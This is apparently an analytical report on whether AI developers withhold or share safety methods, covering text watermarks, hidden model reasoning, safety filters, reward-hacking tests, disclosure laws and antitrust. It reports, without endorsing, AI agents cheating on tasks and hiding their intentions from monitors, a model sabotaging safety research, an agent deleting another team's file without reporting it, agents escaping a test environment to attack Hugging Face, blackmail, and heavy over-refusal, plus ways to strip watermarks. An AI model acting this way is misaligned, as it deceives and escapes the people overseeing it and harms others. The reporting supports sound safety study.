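The total rose every year, and at the pace of early 2026, the three companies would publish 48 papers that year. Competition didn't stop them from publishing safety research, but they may have published a smaller proportion of the research they did. If their safety teams more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, they were probably publishing fewer papers per researcher.

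Google DeepMind's annual paper count fell from 13 to 9 as reports emerged that it was restricting publication, but these counts are too small to show much. A company that averages 11 papers a year will often publish three more or three fewer by chance, and Google DeepMind's pace recovered in 2026.

Delays are also hard to detect from annual counts. Suppose a company finishes one paper a month and begins holding each for six months. It publishes six papers in the first year, because those finished after June have to wait, and 12 in each later year. Its annual count is then the same as before the delay, although its competitors get every method six months late.

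Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI research fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggested that the company was withholding research for competitive reasons and had also become more focused on its Gemini products. But their count covered all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't sell AI models. Part of DeepMind's fall may therefore have another cause, such as a delay in adding recent papers to the database.

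### Why a falling share can mislead

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measured the share of each company's publications that dealt with safety. It covered 59 blog posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind had listed since 2023. A language model sorted them by title alone. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

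The Future of Life Institute's count of Anthropic's safety papers nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while its count for OpenAI fell from 12 to nine. The falling safety share of Anthropic's publications therefore may not mean that the company was becoming more secretive about safety. The two sources count different things, but their results are easy to reconcile. If a company goes from publishing 10 safety articles and five others to publishing 20 and 25, its safety output doubles while the safety share drops from 67% to 44%. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests much the same explanation, that the teams behind products such as Anthropic's coding agent had more to announce.

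The share of a company's papers that are about safety can also rise because the company withholds more of its other research. Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up 16% of companies' papers, compared with 12% of universities'. This could mean companies care more about safety than universities do, or that they withhold much more of their research on making models capable. OpenAI's rising share has the same two possible explanations.

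*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* warns against comparing the companies closely, because Google DeepMind lists individual papers while Anthropic and OpenAI announce selected work on their websites. OpenAI also seems to be more selective than Anthropic. The article mentions reports from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish. These reports are second-hand, but they bear more directly on withholding than changes in safety's share of published research do.

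### Scores for disclosing safeguards

Transparency indices assess what a company has disclosed instead of counting its papers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, several of which concern safeguards added after a model's main training. These questions ask whether a company lists the safeguards, explains which risks each one addresses, reports how well they work, and releases the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. A company could probably satisfy all of these without explaining how to build any of the safeguards.

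The drop in the average score across all 100 questions, from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, isn't good evidence of growing secrecy about safety methods. Most of the questions cover other subjects, such as training data and energy use. The researchers also replaced many questions and raised the standard for others, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being highly transparent. A company in that position would list its safeguards and keep the details to itself.

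The Future of Life Institute also assesses whether companies have explained how they monitor AI systems used by their own staff. OpenAI has described on its website how a powerful model reviews everything its internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. A rival could copy that general design. Two years earlier, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* had found no papers on controlling potentially hostile models. A count limited to papers could easily miss OpenAI's description.

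### What would settle the matter

The best evidence would be an audited list of the safety projects each company had completed, published or not. For each project, the list would need to give the completion date, the date and form of any publication, and the company's reason for delaying publication or leaving out details. It should also record whether the company uses the method in its products, since failure is unlikely to explain why a method in use stayed private.

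Independent experts could then rate each project's commercial value, its relevance to expected rules and its danger if published, without knowing which projects the company had released. If companies published commercially valuable projects less often than equally dangerous projects with less commercial value, that would be strong evidence of a commercial motive. Completion dates would also show whether companies published less after a rival released a better model or a legislature proposed a strict law.

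If companies published 60% of their less valuable projects and 40% of their more valuable ones, an auditor would need a list of about 95 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The Future of Life Institute counted only 114 published papers from the three leading companies in almost three and a half years, so the auditor would probably have to combine several companies' records.

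Companies might leave awkward projects off the list or describe them as capabilities research. An auditor could look for gaps by comparing the list with records of who had used the company's computers and for what. Records of publication review would be easier to collect and would show how often managers refused or delayed a paper. But they would leave out any project whose researchers never asked for permission to publish.

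## Which AI safety methods have been held back, and which released?

No company has published an audited list of the safety methods it has withheld and released. For a few methods, news reports and company statements show roughly when a developer had a working version and what it disclosed. Sometimes two developers had similar methods but made different choices about what to share, which makes their reasons easier to examine.

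### Marking AI-written text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one partly at random. A watermark changes how the model picks. In a simple version that researchers at the University of Maryland published in January 2023, the watermark uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two groups, and makes the model slightly more likely to pick from one of them, called green. The groups change with every token, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can reconstruct the groups and count the green tokens.

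If the groups are the same size, about half the tokens in human writing will be green. For a passage with *g* green tokens out of *T*, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

and reports a watermark if *z* is above about 2.33, which human writing reaches by chance 1% of the time. Suppose the model picks green tokens 60% of the time. In a 200-token passage the detector needs 117 green tokens, and it will find that many in about 70% of watermarked passages. With 400 tokens it succeeds about 95% of the time. Editing does more damage than one might expect, because changing a token also changes the groups for the next one. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 56% still carry the signal, and detection in the 200-token passage falls to about 23%.

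Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a small tournament. *SynthID-Text Interactive Tool* explains that the model draws several plausible candidates, and that values computed from a secret key and the preceding words determine which one wins. The detector combines evidence from the whole passage.

In a public lecture in November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, explained the principle behind the company's watermark and said that it had a working prototype. According to The Decoder (2024), the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

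The company's April 2023 surveys suggest a commercial reason for the delay. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, the Journal reported. Tom's Hardware reported that 69% of users thought an AI detection tool would lead to false accusations. Yet people worldwide supported such a tool by four to one, according to the Journal (quoted in Willison, 2024).

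OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) confirmed that the text watermark existed but gave other reasons for holding it back. OpenAI called the watermark highly accurate but said people could remove it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking the model to insert a special character between words and then deleting those characters. The company also feared that detection would stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It had prioritized marking images and audio, which it considered riskier.

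These concerns are reasonable, but they also applied to Google. In October 2024, Google DeepMind described its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in Nature and released code that any developer could use. Google was already using it to mark Gemini's text, and in a test on nearly 20 million responses, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Google kept Gemini's keys secret because anyone who had them could remove or forge the mark more easily. It may also have risked less than OpenAI, because far more students were using ChatGPT than Gemini.

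OpenAI mainly withheld the use of its watermark rather than the idea, which Aaronson had already disclosed. Academics had also published similar schemes. Withholding the watermark left teachers and publishers without a detector for ChatGPT's text, but did little to hinder rivals that wanted to mark their own.

### What the marking rules changed

In the summer of 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House to develop ways to show users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarking. Columbia Journalism Review contrasted this promise with OpenAI's unreleased tool for marking text. But the detailed commitment covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI didn't break it by leaving text unmarked.

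The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers text. It came into force on 1 August 2024, three days before OpenAI confirmed that it had a watermark. The Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that systems launched after 2 August 2026 must comply from the start, while older systems had until 2 December. A business that builds on another company's model can rely on that company's marking but remains responsible for complying. The European Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the first deadline, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026).

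Anthropic introduced a text watermark that August. InfoQ (2026) reported that it applies across Anthropic's website, coding tool, developer interface and cloud partners' services, and doesn't encode the customer's identity. Anthropic built it on SynthID-Text, according to a Verge report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), so Google's decision to publish that method helped a direct competitor comply with the law.

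OpenAI followed on 5 October. In OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it presented its watermark, textGrain, as a response to the AI Act. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, sets out the plan:

| Who | What OpenAI offers |
|---|---|
| Eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU | Watermark on by default, within weeks |
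| The same products elsewhere | No watermark by default |
| Businesses using OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Watermark optional for some models, in any country |
| Approved researchers and expert organizations | Access to the detector, case by case |

The first two rows are good evidence that the law changed OpenAI's conduct, because the method, company and date are the same in both, and OpenAI turned the watermark on only where a law required marking. The law's effect on Google is harder to see, since Google was marking Gemini's text long before the law required it.

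OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source and to add detail to its technical report. It has already published some unflattering test results. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo noted that the company gave no figures for the comparison.

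California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers only images, video and audio, so it can't explain either company's decision about text. It requires companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in that content and offer a free detection tool. Legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026. OpenAI's treatment of images fits that timetable. In May, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would add Google's SynthID to its images and previewed a public checking tool. OpenAI added audio in July. It gave public trust as its reason and didn't mention California, and the European rule would have required it to mark images anyway.

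### Hidden reasoning

Since 2024 the leading developers have trained models to write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can then read the reasoning and look for signs of trouble, which is how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw text. It said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". The mention of competitive advantage is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive. A rival that can read a model's reasoning can train its own model to imitate that reasoning, and so gain some of the original model's ability without paying for the research.

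OpenAI also had a genuine safety reason for hiding its model's raw reasoning. If it trained the model to make its reasoning presentable, the model might learn to leave out what a monitor needed to see. Without that training, the reasoning can contain offensive or dangerous material, which OpenAI didn't want to show its customers. In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment that supported this concern about training. A monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its systematic cheating on coding tasks, against 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalized the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. OpenAI thus gave its rivals a monitoring method and a warning about training that would undermine it, but withheld the raw reasoning that outsiders would need to monitor OpenAI's own models.

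The Chinese developer DeepSeek made the opposite choice. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that showed users all of its reasoning. Anyone could also download its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A few weeks later OpenAI began showing fuller summaries of its models' reasoning, though not the raw text. Anthropic let users read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, but in May it began summarizing long reasoning in Claude 4. Google also switched to summaries that month. DeepSeek's openness therefore didn't start a general trend. It may have made competitors more careful, since DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's output, which showed how well one model can learn to imitate another.

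In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published a paper arguing that models' readable reasoning is valuable for safety and easy to lose. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, to report the results, and to consider the effect on monitoring before changing how they train. Developers can do this while hiding the reasoning from the public. The paper is evidence that rivals will cooperate on keeping reasoning readable to developers, which puts them at little competitive disadvantage.

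Outsiders can read all the reasoning of models whose weights they can download, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. Users of the leading closed models generally get summaries, which may leave out the most revealing parts, though some outside evaluators have seen more by special arrangement. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. In 72% of cheating episodes, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its reasoning.

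Asking a model about its behavior afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Customers and independent researchers therefore find it harder to check a company's models when the company hides their reasoning. Hiding it does much less to stop rivals from making their own models safer, because each rival can read its own models' reasoning.

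### Training methods and filters

Anthropic published constitutional AI, one of its main training methods, in December 2022. Training on human feedback requires people to judge thousands of answers, some of them unpleasant to read. Constitutional AI replaces much of that work with a list of written principles. The model answers a question, criticizes its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices provide the reward for further training.

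Anthropic released the paper, principles and prompts for Constitutional AI, which were enough for a competent team to try the method, but it did not release the trained model. In January 2026 it published the much longer constitution it now uses for Claude and let anyone reuse the text. Competitors still can't see exactly how Anthropic turns this document into training data, or how it combines this training with the rest of Claude's training.

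In early 2025 Anthropic published a method of building filters from a similar list. The developer writes down which kinds of content to allow and which to block; it might allow instructions for handling household chemicals, for instance, but block instructions for making a nerve agent. A language model then writes thousands of examples of each kind, in different languages and styles, and the developer uses them to train one filter for questions and another for answers. In Anthropic's tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and slightly increased how often Claude refused harmless requests. A year later Anthropic described a version that added about 1% to computing costs.

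Anthropic explained the design but kept the working filters and most of their training data private. There is a good security reason for this, since someone with a copy of a filter can keep testing attacks on it without the developer noticing, then use one that works. Anthropic had little commercial reason to keep the design secret, because few customers pay for such filters.

Other developers have released working filters, mostly for everyday harms:

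| Method | Released | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022) | Paper, principles, prompts | Trained model |
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | Paper, model weights, code to run it | Training data |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Technical report, model weights | Training data |
| Constitutional classifiers (Anthropic, 2025) | Paper | Working filters, most training data |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | Technical report, model weights | Internal filter it derives from, training data |
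| Petri (Anthropic, 2025) | Code and test scenarios | Nothing needed to run it |

Llama Guard is a good example of a spillover from published safety research. Meta took many of the filter's training prompts from a collection that Anthropic had published, relabelled them, and released the filter for anyone to use, including Anthropic's competitors. Meta and Google had a commercial reason to release safety filters, because both give away models and businesses are more likely to build on a free model if it comes with a free filter.

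OpenAI's filter instead reads a policy written by the customer, together with the text to be checked, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. This lets the customer change the rules without retraining the filter. OpenAI also described a similar internal tool and disclosed that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. It publicized an expensive safeguard that it already used, which is consistent with the view that companies mainly have reason to hide expensive safeguards they don't use.

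Petri, in the last row, is a testing tool. One model plays a user and invents a situation, such as a company covering up a crime, while another grades how the model under test behaves. Any developer can run it on its own models or a rival's. But publishing a test can make it less useful for later models, so Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, keeps its own questions private, as it explains in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

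In this group, the companies mostly published the ideas but withheld data and working filters. Fear of attackers is enough to explain why they withheld filters for weapons-related content. It is a less convincing explanation for withholding the details of constitutional training, which would help a rival build a better assistant but be of limited use to a terrorist.

### Preventing cheating on tasks

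Developers have most reason to keep a safety method secret when it fixes reward hacking, because customers notice when a model behaves better. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Outside researchers have published several ways of detecting and reducing such behaviour. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a set of programming tasks for measuring how often agents cheat, and anyone can download its code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that closing off shortcuts with simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the models worse at the tasks. That implies a fall from about 6.5% of episodes to 0.8%.

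Developers have also published relevant work, including OpenAI's paper on monitoring. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to share its developers' aims. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise reduced the other bad behaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. Anthropic said it had started using the technique on Claude. By publishing the technique, it gave competitors a remedy for the most dangerous consequence of cheating, although customers would probably pay more for one that stopped the cheating itself.

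In December 2026 Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
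| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, as we would expect if the two companies had effective methods that they weren't sharing. But the differences within companies are also large. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Secrecy between companies can't explain the 55-point gap between Google's best and worst models, which is much larger than the gap of about seven points between Google's best model and OpenAI's.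 Google may have learned a better method between the two versions, or spent less on training a cheaper model.

The exact ranking is uncertain. Faisal says the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, and notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. An earlier British test put the two leaders in the opposite order. In July 2026 The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its 475 runs on the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of its 475. That difference is small enough to be chance. The test also used older models and a different kind of task, so the figures can't be used to measure how much either company has improved.

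According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that training techniques, and not just a model's ability, substantially affect how much it cheats. Developers with bad scores may therefore lack a technique that others have, or they may know the techniques but not have done the work. Closing off shortcuts is a simple idea, but a developer that trains on thousands of different tasks has to find the loopholes in each one. It can't learn these from a paper, and a rival's list of loopholes would help only where the tasks were similar.

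OpenAI also had a reason of its own to work hard on this. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. GPT-6.2 Astra came out four months later. After an incident like that, a company might easily put more people on the problem, whether or not it had a secret method.

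Some developers may accept more cheating to keep their test scores high. A technique that makes an agent give up when it can't find an honest solution will lower its score on tests that count only finished tasks, so a company that advertises those scores may decide not to use it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that even models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder ones, so training may suppress cheating only when the model can find an honest solution.

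Researchers could test the secrecy explanation by retraining a downloadable model that cheats often, using only published methods, and running it through Gray Swan's scenarios. If its cheating rate fell close to 1%, the other developers would have had the methods they needed all along. If a determined team could get the rate down only to 20%, it would be much more likely that the leaders know something they haven't published.

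### Did anyone wait for a rule?

Text watermarking is the closest case to a developer withholding a method because it expected regulation. OpenAI had a working method but didn't release it while a law that would require one was on its way, then started using it when the law began to apply. The timing would be much the same if OpenAI had been saving the method so that it alone could comply.

But by then OpenAI could not have been the only developer with a suitable method. Google had released one for free almost two years before the rule applied, and Anthropic was using it before OpenAI launched textGrain. OpenAI also plans to make textGrain open source, which suggests it had not been withholding the method to gain an advantage over its rivals.

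There is slightly more reason to suspect the ratchet effect. A company that doesn't want a strict marking rule benefits from stressing how badly watermarks work. According to the Journal, OpenAI's internal documents described its earlier tool as 99.9% effective given enough text, and in 2024 the company called that tool effective even against paraphrasing. Its figures for textGrain are much worse. OpenAI also helped to develop the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content. However, the two sets of claims may be about different methods and are certainly based on different tests, and OpenAI published the low figures more than two months after the Commission had finished its guidelines. OpenAI had also publicly admitted the main weaknesses in August 2024, and two months later anyone could use Google's code to look for them in a similar method.

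The surveys suggest a simpler explanation. Many users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, so OpenAI would have lost business by acting alone. A law that binds every company prevents most of that loss, because a student in Paris who leaves ChatGPT to avoid the watermark should find one in Claude and Gemini too. Outside the EU, OpenAI would still lose business, and it has left the watermark off by default there.

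None of the other cases involves a rule that would have rewarded secrecy in this way. No law was about to require OpenAI to show its models' raw reasoning or to cap how often they cheat, and Anthropic published its filter design while governments were still debating what to require of developers. A company could still be withholding a method in anticipation of a future rule without anyone outside knowing. But where there is evidence of a commercial motive, the company was worried about losing users or helping rivals, and the one rule that clearly changed a company's behaviour led it to use a safety method.

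## Do current laws and industry agreements make sharing easier?

The European marking rule led OpenAI to switch on a safety method, but most other new laws on advanced AI only require developers to describe their safety work. Developers can also share methods privately, though some say antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, makes this risky.

### What the disclosure laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, which they can include in a system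 card. An analysis for the California Legislature described this as a very light-touch approach, much narrower than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's law, but it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks.

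The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, developers send the European Commission's AI Office a full safety framework, along with a report on each of their most capable models.

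| | Published | Sent to the regulator | What the public version may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework; summary of risk assessments for each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets; details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in California |
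| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |

None of the three requires a company to give its rivals a usable method. Under SB 53, a developer could write that it filters questions about pathogens, that an outside group tested the filter, and that the filter stopped nearly every attack. It wouldn't have to say how it built the filter. The company would seldom need its right to redact, because a summary can leave out those details anyway.

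If a company redacts something, both state laws require it to say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. Outsiders can then see whether the company is citing commercial secrecy or public danger, which they usually can't do when a company decides not to publish a paper. But an unpublished method that gives its owner an advantage is a typical trade secret, so protecting that advantage is also a lawful reason to redact it.

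The state laws also cover only catastrophic risks, which they define as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They therefore require the most disclosure about methods that companies have the least commercial reason to withhold, such as filters against biological weapons. They mostly don't cover methods for preventing ordinary reward hacking, which companies have more reason to withhold because customers would pay for them.

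The laws may even encourage some vagueness, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false statements about whether it does. If it describes a safeguard precisely, it has to keep using that safeguard or publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days, whereas a general description leaves it more freedom. New York's demand for detail should reduce this vagueness, although a detailed account of who approves a model's release still doesn't show a rival how to train one.

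Regulators can't easily pass on what they learn either. California and New York both exempt the reports on internal use from public records laws. New York's AI office must produce an annual report from 2028, but it has to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. California protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the authorities, but keeping a safety method from competitors normally doesn't fall into either category.

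Congress was considering several broader laws in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would make the leading developers allow audits by independent organizations, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the act to include rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A separate Senate proposal would reportedly let the commerce secretary send in government auditors. Neither the act nor the Senate proposal had passed by mid-September, when Senate majority leader John Thune said that getting anything done soon would be hard. As reported, both measures concern what auditors may see and would not make a company show its methods to competitors.

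### What companies share privately

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement formally covers dangers and not remedies, but information about a danger can also help a company build a remedy. The Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A company that receives thousands of working jailbreaks can train its own filter on them, which gives it a useful part of the defence without showing it how the sender's filter works.

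Members have also used the agreement to produce joint guidance on how models should answer questions that could help with either research or an attack, and data for testing those answers, which is closer to sharing a method. The organization planned to prepare other tools too sensitive to release publicly, and to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced AI.

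Outsiders can't tell how much difference any of this has made. The Frontier Model Forum's update says that sharing has helped members improve their models' safety but gives no figures or examples. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the exchange works. Participation is voluntary and the system protects members' intellectual property, so a company can presumably join and still keep its most valuable methods to itself.

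The membership is also small. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong, but SpaceXAI and the smaller developers don't, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. SpaceXAI might have a lot to learn from the members, since Grok 4.7 did poorly on Gray Swan's cheating test, though Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse despite Google's membership.

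In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

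Each company learned about weaknesses in its own models and saw which problems its rival thought worth testing, but neither had to explain how it would fix those weaknesses. Cross-testing may still make companies more willing to publish bad news. When Anthropic reported Claude's blackmail in May, the headlines were almost all about Anthropic, whereas in August both companies' faults came out together.

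Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies may have tested only public models because they feared regulators. Commercial caution would explain this choice equally well, since few companies want a competitor to examine a product before launch.

Even less is known about the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that Chris Lehane disclosed on September 15, 2026. Lehane said the companies were trying to "work together to prioritize safety", according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Anthropic and Google didn't immediately comment. The report doesn't mention any company sharing a method with another, and the talks may have been mainly about the pace of development, which Amodei had addressed in writing three days before Lehane's disclosure.

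### Sharing a method and agreeing to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal regardless of the justification.

Two developers that exchange a technique for training safer models are normally unlikely to fall under the stricter rule. Each still decides what to build, when to release it and how much to charge, and customers may get better products. The legal risk grows if the companies also share their prices, costs or release plans. It would be greater still if they agreed not to improve on the shared technique, much as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

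Competitors that agree to pause supply less than they otherwise would, or supply it later. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers three ways to pause. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and orders any pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test can still delay another company's product. A formal agreement among the developers carries the most legal risk. Felstead notes that the terms that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed.

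Saying that the pause was for safety might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers wouldn't want to spend years finding out. A company that loses a private antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

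Felstead argues more generally that uncertainty deters companies even from cooperation that a court would probably allow. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A safety researcher who wants to call someone at a rival company must now wait for a lawyer to consider the particular facts. Just Security argues that busy researchers often won't bother, and that the problem is worse for startups with few lawyers. It adds that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries in off-the-record discussions.

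Companies already have some protection for joint research. A 1984 law, since renamed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Just Security objects that the law's notification procedure suits formal contracts better than quick conversations between researchers. The objection is fair for urgent threats, but a company that wants to give its rivals a finished training method has time to write a contract.

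### The campaign for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, through a standards body or antitrust waivers. Sam Altman supported the call to slow down but said work on safety need not wait for a waiver, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Lehane also saw no need for a waiver and pointed out that airlines already cooperate on safety.

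These positions may differ less than they seem. Amodei wanted developers to coordinate the speed of their work, which carries the most legal risk. Airlines, by contrast, share safety information without agreeing to fly less. If OpenAI's talks with its rivals were limited to testing and technical problems, its lawyers could reasonably worry less.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had already introduced a bill in July. Senator Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) argues that legal uncertainty discourages developers from collaborating on threat assessments, testing or safeguards. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt two kinds of conduct:

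- exchanging information or assistance about a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over an AI system. Assistance includes software, data and staff.
- agreeing to delay or limit an AI system in order to reduce such a risk, provided that the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing.

The first would clearly cover many safety methods, including a filter's design and the data used to train it. But companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, and only an insubstantial part of what they did could serve any other purpose. If sued, the companies would have to prove this. A company that received a method would also need internal controls to limit its use for anything else.

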